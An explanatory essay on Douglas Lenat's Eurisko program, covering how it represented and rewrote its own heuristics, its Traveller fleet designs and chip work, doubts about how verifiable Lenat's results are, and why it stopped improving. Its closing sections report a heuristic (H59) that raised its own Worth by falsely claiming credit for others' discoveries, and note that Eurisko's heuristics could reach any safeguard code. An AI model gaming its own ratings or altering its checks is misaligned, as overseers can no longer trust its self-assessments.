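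## How did Eurisko rewrite its own rules?

Lenat wanted Eurisko to supply its own heuristics, whereas an ordinary compiler depends on programmers for new optimizations. He conceived the project in 1976, the year he completed its predecessor, AM, which could use only the heuristics he had given it.

### How AM found concepts

AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics. It had no concept of number. As Lenat explained in *AM* (1976), his doctoral thesis at Stanford, the program kept a record of each concept with about 25 named fields, or slots, for things like its definition, examples and generalizations. Most slots began empty. AM worked by choosing a slot and trying to fill it, which often led it to create a new concept with empty slots of its own. It kept possible tasks on a list called an agenda, with reasons for doing each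 one. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and ran the heuristics that applied.

AM defined each concept with a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. It made new concepts by altering these programs. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) traces how this led AM from the equality of sets to the idea of number.

One of AM's tasks was to find examples of equal sets. Following one heuristic, it tested random pairs of sets, and very few were equal. A second heuristic, which applied whenever more than 90 percent of such tests failed, added a task to AM's agenda to look for more general versions of equality. When AM reached that task, it applied a third heuristic to the Lisp definition of equality, which compared the first elements of two lists, compared the remainders in the same way, and required both comparisons to succeed. This produced two new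 definitions, each with a different comparison removed.

Without the comparison of remainders, the program tested only whether two lists began with the same element, which was not much use. Dropping the comparison of first elements instead turned it into a test of whether two lists have the same length, because it removed one element at a time from each list and checked that both ran out together. AM went on from there to numbers and arithmetic.

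Another heuristic, which was to take a known function and study the inputs that give extreme outputs, led AM to prime numbers. For the function that lists a number's divisors, these inputs included the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.

AM could alter its concepts but not its heuristics, which Lenat describes as opaque lumps of Lisp code that AM could run but not inspect. The heuristics also limited AM's search. In many programs heuristics only rule out unpromising moves, but AM's also proposed moves, so removing one left AM with less to do. Lenat blamed AM's later decline on its lack of heuristics about numbers when it moved on from sets.

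### Units, slots and Worth

Lenat designed Eurisko to treat heuristics as one more subject to explore, as he describes in his 1983 paper *EURISKO*. The program stored everything it worked on in records called units, made up of slots like those in AM. The journalist George Johnson pictured the units as boxes whose slots often refer to other boxes.

For example, Lenat typed in a unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game that Eurisko learned to play. Its IsA slot listed the classes it belonged to, such as defensive weapons. Its AttackInfo slot named another unit, which held figures for the gun's accuracy at short and long range. Other slots recorded who created the unit and when.

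Each kind of slot had a unit too. The unit for IsA recorded that Examples was the inverse of IsA, so when Lenat entered the energy gun as a defensive weapon, Eurisko could add it to the examples of defensive weapons. The same unit recorded which other units could have an IsA slot, and whether Eurisko should store the slot's values or work them out each time. Heuristics accessed a slot's value in the same way however Eurisko obtained it, so the program could reorganize its records without rewriting its rules.

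Eurisko rated its units from 0 to 1000. The energy gun's unit had a Worth, which measured how useful energy guns were on a ship, and a MyWorth, which measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's own research. Both started at 500. Worth gradually fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns. MyWorth fell to 400 after Eurisko looked for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little of interest. Heuristics also had ratings, and when several applied to a task, Eurisko chose between them partly by favouring a higher Worth.

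### Topics, tasks and rules

Eurisko ran three loops, one inside another. Each selected something to work on, worked on it, and then reviewed what had happened.

Eurisko's outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory, games or the physics of electronic devices. Each topic had its own agenda, whereas AM had only one agenda in total. Eurisko stayed with a topic for at least a few minutes of computing time, and in rare cases for days. Lenat reasoned that research in a field tends to slow down between bursts of discovery, so a program that changed topics at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries.

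The middle loop took a task from the topic's agenda, such as finding prime numbers that are also palindromes. Before starting, it checked the reasons for the task again, since they can stop being valid while a task waits. If the task's rating fell below that of the next one, Eurisko put it back on the agenda and checked the new top task. Waiting almost never raised a task's rating, so Eurisko could safely leave the lower tasks unchecked. When a task failed, Eurisko usually returned it to the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

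The inner loop chose and ran heuristics, each of which was supposed to take about a minute. To find heuristics that might apply to a concept, Eurisko looked at the concept's own unit and then at the units for more general concepts. A heuristic about weapons, for instance, would also apply to energy guns. Searching this way meant Eurisko didn't have to check every heuristic. It tested each candidate's conditions, carried out the actions of those whose conditions were met, and recorded how long the actions took and which units they created.

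Heuristics also managed the agendas. One was to split an agenda into about three smaller ones if it had more than four times as many tasks as the average agenda. In one run, Eurisko gave the war game a separate agenda from other games, then merged the two days later when it was running out of things to try there. The loops themselves were units, because Lenat hoped Eurisko would learn to improve them, but its attempts always introduced bugs.

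### Rules that work on rules

Each heuristic was also a unit. The table shows some of the slots of one heuristic from Lenat's 1982 paper. This heuristic is a version of the rule that led AM to generalize equality. A predicate is a test with a true-or-false answer.

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| If-just-finished-a-task-dealing-with | A predicate P |
| If-truly-relevant | P is true less than 5 percent as often as an average predicate |
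| If-resources-available | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 cells of memory |
| Then-add-task-to-agenda | Look for generalizations of P |
| Then-modify-slots | Lower the Worth of P by 10 percent and that of its specializations by 50 percent; raise that of its generalizations by 20 percent |
| Worth | 600 |
| Origin | A specialized version of the rule Modify-predicate |

Eurisko represented heuristics and mathematical functions as units with many of the same slots, so it could run a heuristic on another heuristic just as it ran one on a function. For example, one rule lowered the Worth of anything that had produced many results, all of them worthless. It could apply to a mathematical operation, to another heuristic, or in principle to itself.

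Lenat saw no need for a separate class of meta-rules, or rules about rules, because the same rules could work on both ordinary concepts and other rules. Eurisko later defined such a class itself, and kept it because these rules usually took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Testing a rule might mean creating and testing a dozen concepts. The rules in the new class still worked on both.

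*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a heuristic that wrote other heuristics. It looked for two slots in a unit that could hold the same type of value, then wrote a rule to study cases where the two values are equal. From the unit for functions, it produced a rule to see what happens when both inputs of a function are the same. Making the inputs equal turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Lenat points out that if the function is "compile", the rule suggests having a compiler compile itself. The heuristic also produced a rule to look for a function's fixed points.

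A heuristic could even produce a better version of itself. One rule made new concepts by filling one slot with the contents of another, which tended to take a lot of time. When Eurisko applied this rule to the rule itself, it produced a copy with an added condition that plenty of processor time be available before the next task. The copy proved more useful. Its Worth rose while the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

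### What happened to H12

Most edits were less successful. In the 1983 paper on Eurisko's design, Lenat uses a heuristic called H12 to show what the program did when an edit went wrong.

Eurisko had used the heuristic H12 many times. Another heuristic was to generalize any operator with a record of success, and heuristics counted as operators. Eurisko therefore put the task of finding generalizations of H12 on an agenda.

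When Eurisko reached the task, several heuristics applied. One of them dealt with H12's If-Potentially-Relevant slot, a quick test that ruled out situations where H12 would be no use. The test joined its conditions with AND, so all of them had to be true. The heuristic replaced AND with OR, so one true condition was enough. This produced a new rule, H12′, whose test passed much more often than H12's.

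But a heuristic also had to pass a slower, more exact test in its If-Truly-Relevant slot, and H12′ passed that test no more often than H12. The edit only sent more cases to the slower test, which rejected them. It also did not make the quick test noticeably faster.

Eurisko detected the failure and deleted H12′. It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

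- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalize the If-Potentially-Relevant slot of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in a slot. (AND and OR are connectives.)

Rules based on a single bad experience are often wrong or too sweeping, so Eurisko at first followed each of these rules only some of the time and recorded in detail how well the rule worked. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

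Those two rules could then affect any later attempt to generalize a heuristic, so Eurisko had changed how it would make future changes. But the first rule bans a particular edit without including the reason it fails, so it would not help Eurisko recognize a different edit that fails for the same reason.

Lenat's 1982 paper describes a similar episode, possibly the same one, with different details. The original heuristic recommended making specialized versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. Its If-Potentially-Relevant slot joined two conditions with AND, and Eurisko replaced AND with an operator that checked only the first. The new version no longer checked whether Eurisko had already chosen a slot to specialize, and it kept adding tasks, which led to a flood of new concepts. Another heuristic detected the flood, deleted the faulty version and wrote several rules to prevent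 it from happening again. One banned replacing AND in any heuristic's If slots. Lenat calls this rule completely new, but adds that Eurisko built it from templates it already had.

Lenat also measured how much such rules helped. Eurisko had produced 298 variants of the original specializing heuristic by applying the heuristic to itself, and nearly all of them were useless. Lenat took the four new heuristics that Eurisko had rated highest, added them to its starting set, and reran it from the beginning. One of the four was the ban on replacing AND. Two others limited specialization to slots that helped define a concept or had a high Worth. The fourth discarded any new concept whose defining slots matched those of an existing one.

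| Variants of the specializing heuristic | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially more useful than the original | 2 | 2 |
| Looked more specialized but were not | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often and did the same thing | 180 | 9 |
| Too specialized ever to apply | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |

With the new rules, the share of new heuristics that might be useful rose from less than 1 percent to about 5 percent. Eurisko worked on 75 tasks instead of 500 and took 9 minutes of processor time instead of 34, but it found the same number of promising variants, two. Unlike a self-compiled compiler, Eurisko could spend the time it saved on further research.

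The harmful variants were harder to prevent, and Lenat could eliminate the remaining four only by writing new heuristics by hand. The paper gives figures for just one rerun, which is not enough to estimate k, the return on reinvestment.

### New kinds of slot

Eurisko's early heuristics were much harder to edit than AM's definitions. Each had one If slot and one Then slot, and many of these slots contained more than a page of Lisp. When Lenat let the heuristics alter one another, the results were repeatedly terrible. A small change to a long program usually breaks it. AM's edits had worked largely because the definitions it altered were only a few lines long and short Lisp programs often correspond to meaningful mathematical concepts.

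Lenat solved this by dividing the heuristics into smaller pieces. Many of them, for example, printed a message just before they finished. He created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing commands there and deleted them from the Then slots. He did the same for other kinds of condition and action until no general If or Then slots remained. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko's edits began to produce a high proportion of useful heuristics. Each slot now held a short piece of code with a known purpose, so a change to it was more likely to make sense.

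Older heuristics remained usable after a slot was divided. Lenat explains that Eurisko could assemble the contents of a large slot from the smaller ones whenever a rule needed them. Heuristics whose conditions were still in one piece also continued to run.

New subjects needed new slots, and Eurisko had heuristics for creating them. One applied when a kind of slot had, on average, three times as many entries as other kinds. This happened to the Parts slot when Eurisko began designing computer chips, because some devices had dozens or hundreds of parts. The heuristic proposed dividing the slot, and another suggested ways to group the entries, such as by their format or by how Eurisko used them. Eurisko grouped them by format and replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, wires and different regions of the chip. It could then adapt its heuristics about parts in general to deal with gates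 alone.

Eurisko could also make a slot by combining two others. Lenat's example is CanTrigger, a slot that lists the other heuristics a heuristic might trigger. It combines a slot for the conjectures a heuristic makes with a slot for the conditions under which a heuristic applies. If one heuristic's conjecture implies that another's conditions hold, running the first may trigger the second. With n kinds of slot and m relations between pairs of slots, there are m × n² possible combinations, so a hundred slots and ten relations would give 100,000. Most would be useless, so Eurisko used heuristics to choose promising ones and delete those that didn't help.

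With the right slots, Eurisko could write a new heuristic by adding a single word. One slot, DefinedUsing, listed the concepts Eurisko had used to define a given concept. Another, GoodConjecUnits, listed the concepts that appeared in interesting conjectures about that concept. For prime numbers, the function "divisors of" appeared in both. A heuristic found the same overlap in many other units, and Eurisko recorded in the unit for DefinedUsing that the slot's entries also belonged in GoodConjecUnits. From then on, whenever Eurisko used Y to define X, it searched for interesting conjectures connecting X and Y. Written out in full, this new heuristic would have been a rule with an If part and a Then part, but Eurisko only had to add the name of one slot to the unit for the other, along with a note of the heuristic that justified it.

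Each new kind of slot extended the language in which Eurisko wrote its heuristics. According to Lenat, Eurisko defined a new kind for about every seven heuristics it found.

### What Eurisko could change

By 1983 Eurisko could change most of the material it worked with. It could create, edit and delete concepts and heuristics, change their Worth, define new kinds of slot, and divide or merge agendas. It could also choose or assemble an interpreter for a particular task, the procedure that sets the order for testing and running the relevant heuristics. It could change some of its own Lisp code too. Units described about half of the program's functions and 200 of the most common functions in the version of Lisp it used. Eurisko occasionally improved its code by replacing one equality test with a faster one, but most of these replacements were useless or introduced bugs.

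Lenat supplied much of Eurisko's starting material. He wrote the program in a language he had built with Russ Greiner and Greg Harris. He chose the subjects and provided most of the initial concepts and heuristics, including 146 units that he and his colleagues added by hand for the war game. He also supplied the basic operations for altering a unit, such as combining two definitions or weakening a condition, and expected new ones to be rare. During long runs he checked the results and removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable. After one heuristic inflated its own Worth, he set aside a small amount of code that the rest of Eurisko could not modify.

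## What did Eurisko achieve, and how much of it was its own work?

Lenat tried Eurisko on eight subjects. By his account, it made its most valuable discoveries in two that people had barely explored, a war game and the design of three-dimensional computer chips. It had more modest results in elementary mathematics and in Lisp, the programming language it was written in.

### Designing a fleet for Traveller

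In Trillion Credit Squadron, the tournament version of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits, and the fleets then fight. A ship has about 50 characteristics, such as the thickness of its armour, with around ten options for each. That allows roughly 10^50 different ships, and a fleet can have up to 100 of them, so no computer could test every fleet. The battles needed little tactical skill and the better fleet usually won, so Eurisko only had to design a fleet.

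Lenat had never played the game or watched anyone play it. The 146 units he added for the game included three heuristics for managing simulated battles. He also gave Eurisko a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers thought a fleet like this was the best possible, based on calculations using linear programming, a standard mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources.

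Eurisko first changed this fleet at random, for instance by altering the number of ships or their weapons. It discarded illegal designs and made the others fight. After each battle it listed the differences between the two fleets and wrote several rules that would each have favoured the winner. If the winning fleet had more ships and thicker armour, for example, one rule might be to build more ships and another to add armour. Eurisko checked these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one passed, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.

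The surviving rules then limited which changes Eurisko tried next, so each battle could improve the search for better fleets. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the rules involved, lowered their ratings and tried a very different design.

Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes to simulate. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of battles at about 10,000. By the summer of 1982 Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on the game.

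The surviving rules favoured smaller ships, more of them, and heavier armour. Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, while most of its rivals had about 20. In a copy of the fleet list that collins355 posted in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, 75 of the 96 ships are armoured missile ships of a single type, with hulls made from small asteroids. Eurisko had also arrived at a general heuristic of choosing a nearly extreme solution in almost every design decision. The missile ships were therefore slightly more agile than the minimum, and the fleet was slightly smaller than the maximum.

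### The tournaments of 1981 and 1982

The July 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California, was a six-round knockout. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. After four exchanges Eurisko had 46 ships and the opponent had one. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and later opponents gave up within two exchanges.

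A ship that Eurisko had found by accident decided the final. In one simulated battle, the only survivor of a fleet was a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. Eurisko made it a rule to include such a ship. The other finalist resigned after Lenat pointed out that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, Lenat could leave only this ship in the front line, repair all the others behind it, and start the battle again, as many times as he needed to win.

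The organizers then banned repairs and made other rule changes. They announced the final rules for 1982 only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that this would not have been enough time to design the 1981 fleet. Many of Eurisko's best designs had become illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still worked. The nearly extreme heuristic quickly led to a ship with almost no defence, which played a key role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were fast and unarmoured, whereas most of the 1981 ships had been slow and heavily armoured. Eurisko won again. According to Lenat, the organizers said they would stop holding the tournaments if it won a third time, and he did not enter again.

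Lenat was clear that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game, which had little to do with real naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most of its ships in 1981 also carried one laser, mainly so that enemy fire might destroy the laser instead of something useful. The 1982 rules opened new loopholes, including one that let a fleet benefit from sinking its own damaged ships, which would otherwise have slowed it down.

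Lenat thought Eurisko's lack of common sense helped here. Most players designed fleets that would have been reasonable in a real war, so they overlooked designs that only made sense under the rules of Traveller.

But some human players found similar designs. The runner-up in 1981 had a fleet like Eurisko's, though less extreme. In *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft that Lenat kept in his files, Housman (1982) wrote that "rocks" had won that year's tournaments and that nuclear missiles were the best weapon. There were three national competitions in 1981, with no play-off between the winners, and accounts differ on whether the other two winning fleets were conventional.

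### The 60/40 split

Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40 percent. He did not say how he arrived at these figures, so they are best read as an impression.

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's work about every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run. This comes to roughly a hundred reviews in 1,300 hours. He removed bad heuristics and rewarded those he understood and liked.

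Lenat thought that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. Eurisko came up with every innovative design and design rule, and recognized how important most of them were. Lenat recognized the importance of the rest. He also caught mistakes that Eurisko would have corrected only after wasting a great deal of time.

Lenat's ignorance of the game makes it unlikely that he steered Eurisko towards a fleet he already had in mind. But he had done much to make the problem solvable. He chose a game that a computer could simulate and in which strange designs could win. He also largely devised the way Eurisko represented design rules. He said that Eurisko's apparent power came from how good this representation was, and that its method of learning from battles involved no new techniques.

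Lenat's reviews make it hard to judge how well Eurisko could improve itself on its own. A bad heuristic can produce more bad heuristics, so removing one early also prevents the ones it would have produced. The return on reinvestment, k, may therefore have been lower for Eurisko alone than for Eurisko and Lenat together. Lenat did not report a comparable run without reviews, which would have shown how much difference they made.

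### Five hundred hours of mathematics

Lenat first gave Eurisko mathematics, starting it with the same concepts of set theory as AM. He, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50 more general ones. Lenat later added concepts from number theory. Eurisko had discovered most of these concepts itself, but Lenat had tidied them up by hand, in one case replacing a slow method of factoring numbers with an efficient one.

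Eurisko started with about 200 mathematical concepts, ran for about 500 hours and considered another thousand concepts. It rated 200 of the new ones interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. These 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot, 4 of which applied only to heuristics.

About 20 percent of the concepts Eurisko considered were valuable, but only about 1 percent were valuable heuristics. It found one of these heuristics every 45 hours on average. It spent roughly half its time on results that AM had mostly found already, a quarter on what Lenat called "awful concepts", and a quarter on trying to create heuristics and slots.

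One of the new heuristics concerned inverse functions, which undo other functions. Eurisko could multiply numbers quickly, but it was slow at the inverse, finding all the ways to factor a number. From a few cases like this, it derived the rule that it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute an inverse function, even if it is needed only once. Lenat thought Eurisko would have run better if it had started with this rule.

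This advice is useful, but it applies to computing in general. Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had left little for such a simple method to find, or that he had organized Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

### Chips and an expert's advice

Eurisko spent about ten times as long on chip design as on Traveller, which would be over 10,000 hours. For each device it generated, it worked out how the outputs depended on the inputs, compared this with known functions, and rated the result. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

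At first Eurisko combined basic materials and electric fields. It soon rediscovered several well-known devices, including the diode and a common type of transistor. Lenat explained that it found them because they had short descriptions in the language he had given it. But James Gibbons, the project's expert at Stanford University, decided that Eurisko was working at too low a level. Lenat switched it to designing the paths along which current flows, so that Gibbons could look for a way to build any promising design.

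A systematic search at this level found a very compact memory circuit. Johnson mentions a memory cell, possibly the same one, that may have had limited use because its most efficient form was on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist.

Lenat then went back to guiding the search with heuristics, and those that favoured symmetry led almost immediately to Eurisko's best device. It computed two logical functions at once, OR (true if at least one input is true) and NAND (true unless both inputs are true). When the devices were stacked in a three-dimensional array, neighbours could share parts, so each device needed only one region of each material. The device became the basic building block of the project's chip designs. Eurisko also acquired a few heuristics for arranging the layers of a chip, such as running the wires north to south in every second metal layer and east to west in the others.

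Gibbons's advice changed the problem Eurisko was solving. Eurisko found the NAND and OR device only after a person had chosen a better level of description.

### A faster equality test

Lisp has two common tests of equality. EQ checks whether two expressions refer to the same object in memory, and EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents. Two separate copies of a shopping list are EQUAL but not EQ. EQ is faster because it doesn't have to compare the contents.

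Lenat gave Eurisko units for two Lisp equality tests, EQ and EQUAL, without telling it how they were related. After collecting examples, Eurisko correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. It then used one of its heuristics to propose making EQUAL try EQ first. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster, because his version of Lisp had a bug that made EQUAL unnecessarily slow when both expressions referred to the same object. The bug was soon fixed, so this gain, like a compiler's gain from compiling itself, was available only once.

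Because of the same conjecture, Eurisko tried to swap the two tests in its own code, but most of these attempts failed. It also worked out for itself the idea of an atom, a basic symbol used to build Lisp expressions. It could then damage the system it ran on by overwriting parts of atoms, which Lenat found hard to prevent.

Eurisko learned from some of its mistakes. It often tried to make a test more general by removing one of the conditions joined by AND. This worked when the conditions were independent. But if a test checks first whether x is a number and then whether x is greater than 3, removing the first condition can cause an error when x is a word. Eurisko formed a heuristic that distinguished these two uses of AND and recommended removing conditions only when their order did not matter.

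### Better results and better rules

Eurisko could improve by finding a better solution to a problem, a better rule for finding solutions, or a better rule for finding rules. The table sorts some of its discoveries by what they improved.

| Discovery | What it improved |
|---|---|
| The 96-ship fleet | Results in the 1981 tournament |
| The nearly extreme heuristic | The search for fleets, including under the 1982 rules |
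| The NAND and OR device | Chip designs |
| Trying EQ before EQUAL | The speed of programs that used EQUAL, including Eurisko |
| Looking for fast ways to compute inverse functions | The speed of later research |
| The ban on replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's If slots | The search for new heuristics |

Eurisko used what it learned from earlier battles to change how it designed later fleets. A program can also win a tournament by generating fleets with a fixed method and keeping the winners, in which case its fleets improve but it gets no better at improving itself.

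The 1982 win is the best evidence from Traveller that the learning lasted, since Eurisko needed less time to find a good fleet under new rules. But it is hard to tell how much of the time saved was due to its heuristics, because Lenat and Eurisko also had a working simulator and a year's experience. Lenat did not publish a run from scratch under the 1982 rules for comparison.

Another of Lenat's experiments did include a comparison, though he gave no figures for it in the 1983 paper. Eurisko simulated animals that competed and reproduced with mutations. The animals hardly improved when the mutations were random, but improved quickly when heuristics guided them. For example, if an animal had become worse at fighting, one heuristic made it more likely to become better at noticing predators. Lenat reported that Eurisko easily learned such heuristics from earlier generations.

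These results show that Eurisko's heuristics could improve its search for solutions. There is much less evidence that they improved its search for heuristics. The main example is the rerun described earlier, in which four of Eurisko's own rules raised the share of potentially useful heuristics from less than 1 percent to about 5 percent. The mathematics results don't settle the matter because Lenat gave the total number of heuristics found in 500 hours, but not when Eurisko found each one or which earlier discoveries it depended on. If most of the 11 valuable heuristics came from earlier discoveries, k might have been substantial for a while, but if they all came from the heuristics Lenat had supplied, k would have been close to zero.

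### How much of this can anyone check?

Most of the evidence comes from Lenat. Johnson's article relies on interviews with him and on the 1983 paper. A gaming magazine, *The Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, published a list of the 1981 fleet, which supports the broad outline of Lenat's account but not every detail. For example, the list includes seven small, very agile ships, where Lenat's paper mentions one. No list of the 1982 fleet seems to have survived. About 35 years after the tournaments, a Traveller player called petedavies searched for material on them and found little apart from the 1981 list, Lenat's paper, two magazine-style articles and some forum posts.

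Researchers had already raised the problem with Lenat's earlier program, AM. In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and that research reported this way gave others no stable base to build on. They also suspected that AM's procedure for choosing what to do was more complicated than Lenat had said.

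Lenat agreed with their general point about reporting standards. He maintained that he had described AM's procedure correctly, but conceded that he had not described its heuristics in enough detail. Some of the 243 heuristics in his thesis were parts of larger blocks of code. There were about 150 blocks, and some were very big. The missing detail matters because Lenat had credited AM's success to its heuristics, and other researchers could not see exactly what those heuristics did.

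In their published reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave much more credit to how a program represents its concepts. They also accepted that Lenat should have made AM's code available, but he never published the code of either program.

Other researchers therefore had to work from Lenat's descriptions. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) partly rebuilt both programs and questioned whether AM had discovered numbers. AM had found a way to turn any list into an equally long list of identical symbols, so that three apples and three chairs would both become T, T, T. Haase pointed out that Lenat himself had named these lists "Numbers" and so connected them with the general idea of quantity, which means that some of what looked like AM's insight was Lenat's.

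In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) complained that Lenat had offered three different explanations of AM's success and failure without testing any of them rigorously. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had rediscovered addition, multiplication, logarithms and other operations by applying a set of concept-building steps by brute force. Dietterich took this as evidence that AM's heuristics mattered less than Lenat had thought. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of Eurisko's results.

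For decades such a test would have been difficult, because Lenat said he had kept no copy of either program. The code turned up in November 2023, shortly after his death. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the search began with file names in Lenat's thesis, which led to SAILDART, an archive of old files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. The archive held AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller, all behind a password while Lenat was alive.

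A programmer called seveno4 then got Eurisko running with almost no changes on Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of Xerox's Lisp system. The published instructions cover how to compile and start the program, but include no results from Traveller, mathematics or chip design. Nobody appears to have reproduced Eurisko's original results in those areas yet.

Repeating Eurisko's original runs would take more than the code, since Lenat edited its heuristics throughout them. But researchers could now run it without a reviewer to see how far it gets. Eurisko's units record which person or heuristic created them, so a complete record of a long run could show how many useful heuristics earlier heuristics had created.

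## Why did Eurisko stop improving?

In his 1983 paper, Lenat reported "more and more success" at getting Eurisko to find heuristics, and he planned to concentrate on chip design next. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that a shortage of knowledge had "ultimately doomed" both Eurisko and its predecessor, AM.

Neither paper shows the gains shrinking. Nobody appears to have published a curve of Eurisko's improvement from round to round, or even month to month. Its plateau is therefore much less well documented than a compiler's, and any explanation has to rely on incidents, a few totals and Lenat's changing opinions.

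### Short programs and long ones

Lenat's earliest explanation concerned AM. In *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), he reported that AM defined about 300 new concepts in a couple of hours, about half of them already well known in mathematics. As AM ran longer, its concepts moved further from the ones it had started with, and its fixed set of heuristics became less effective. Lenat concluded that AM needed heuristics for making new heuristics. He expected its most general rules to do this once he had rewritten each heuristic as a concept.

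When Eurisko's first attempts produced almost nothing useful, Lenat went back to the question of why AM had worked in the first place.

Lenat found that AM had mostly been editing short Lisp programs, which often correspond to useful mathematical ideas. For example, its definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its elements was also a set. By replacing "set" with "list" in both places, AM could define a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept, without needing to understand either definition.

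AM built new definitions out of old ones. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its hit rate, the share of new concepts that turned out to be useful, fell. The hit rate was even lower for Eurisko's early heuristics, which had page-long slots.

A simple model shows how much the length of a piece of code can matter. Suppose a change to one line has a 5 percent chance of clashing with each of the other lines. The change then avoids a clash about 90 percent of the time in a 3-line piece (0.95²), but only about 5 percent of the time in a 60-line piece (0.95⁵⁹). The 5 percent chance is invented, but Lenat gives 60 and 3 lines as the average lengths of the code in a heuristic's slots before and after he divided them up.

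The hit rate also affects k, the return on reinvestment. If Eurisko tried 20 changes to each useful heuristic, it would need a hit rate of 5 percent to get one new useful heuristic from each old one. With a hit rate of 1 percent, it would get only one from every five old ones, and the gains would soon die out.

Eurisko's work on Lisp programs supports the explanation. It succeeded only with Lisp functions that had units, with their code divided among slots, and not with those that were single blocks of code. For example, the code in a slot for defining new concepts nearly always copied an existing unit and modified it, taking about 10 seconds per new unit. Changes that followed this pattern usually made sense, while changes to a large block of unfamiliar code almost never did. Lenat doesn't say how many changes of each kind Eurisko tried.

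### Who redesigned the heuristics?

People did most of the work of dividing the heuristics into smaller pieces. Lenat writes that over the years he and his colleagues found themselves "defining more and more kinds of slots". They were slow to see that this was the answer. Lenat began trying to get a program to learn heuristics in 1976 but did not consider a new set of slots until 1979. He acknowledges that the computer scientist Saul Amarel had foreseen both the problem and its solution in the 1960s.

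Eurisko later defined slots itself, adding a new kind when a piece of code did not fit any existing slot. But it could not have made the first and largest part of the improvement, because by Lenat's account it wrote few good heuristics until the pieces of code were smaller.

The biggest known rise in Eurisko's hit rate therefore came mostly from outside its self-improvement loop, much as a compiler gets better when programmers add a new optimization. Lenat expected Eurisko to get bogged down eventually unless it could keep adding slots itself. It was able to add slots, but he published no later figures for its code length or hit rate. Long definitions explain AM's decline and Eurisko's slow start well. They explain Eurisko's plateau only if its heuristics outgrew their slots again, and there is no record of whether they did.

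### Changing the control code

Even with shorter pieces of code, Eurisko could not improve the procedures that ran it. Its changes to its three main loops always caused bugs, which Lenat blamed on an "inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on".

The units for the loops also helped Eurisko explain to a user what it was doing and why. They recorded how long each function normally took, which let Eurisko detect when it might be in an endless loop. Many times, it found that a heuristic it had written spent longer on its relevance test, which was meant to be quick, than on the more exact test that followed. Eurisko could correct faults like this because Lenat had specified how the two tests should compare, but nobody had given it a similar standard for judging a new way of choosing tasks.

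Unlike a compiler's optimizations, Eurisko's changes to its loops were meant to alter its behaviour, so it had to test whether the new behaviour was better. This would have been difficult even without bugs. Eurisko could test a new fleet in a simulated battle within half an hour, but it might take days of research to measure whether a new way of choosing tasks led to more discoveries. The altered loop would also be running the test, so a fault in it could spoil the results.

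Despite these failures, Eurisko could still improve by writing heuristics and by choosing or assembling the procedure that applied them to a particular task. But the failures might have mattered more over time. Haase argued in 1986 that a discovery program must eventually revise its own search method to keep making progress, because adding concepts also adds possible combinations of concepts, which makes a method that worked well at first less effective. Eurisko could revise the heuristics that guided its search, but not the loops that used them.

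### The heuristic that took credit for other discoveries

Eurisko also had to judge which of its new heuristics were good. One of the first it wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of 1000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but could not see what H59 was doing so well. They watched it and found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

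Eurisko favoured heuristics with a high Worth, so if nobody had noticed H59, the program could have spent much of its time running it and writing similar heuristics.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics had access to all of its code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally put a small part of the code beyond their reach, but this meant Eurisko could no longer improve that part.

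Another heuristic came out of what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment". According to this heuristic, all the heuristics that Eurisko had written were terrible and should be deleted. Eurisko had written this one too, so it applied to itself. Luckily, it was among the first that Eurisko deleted, and the rest survived.

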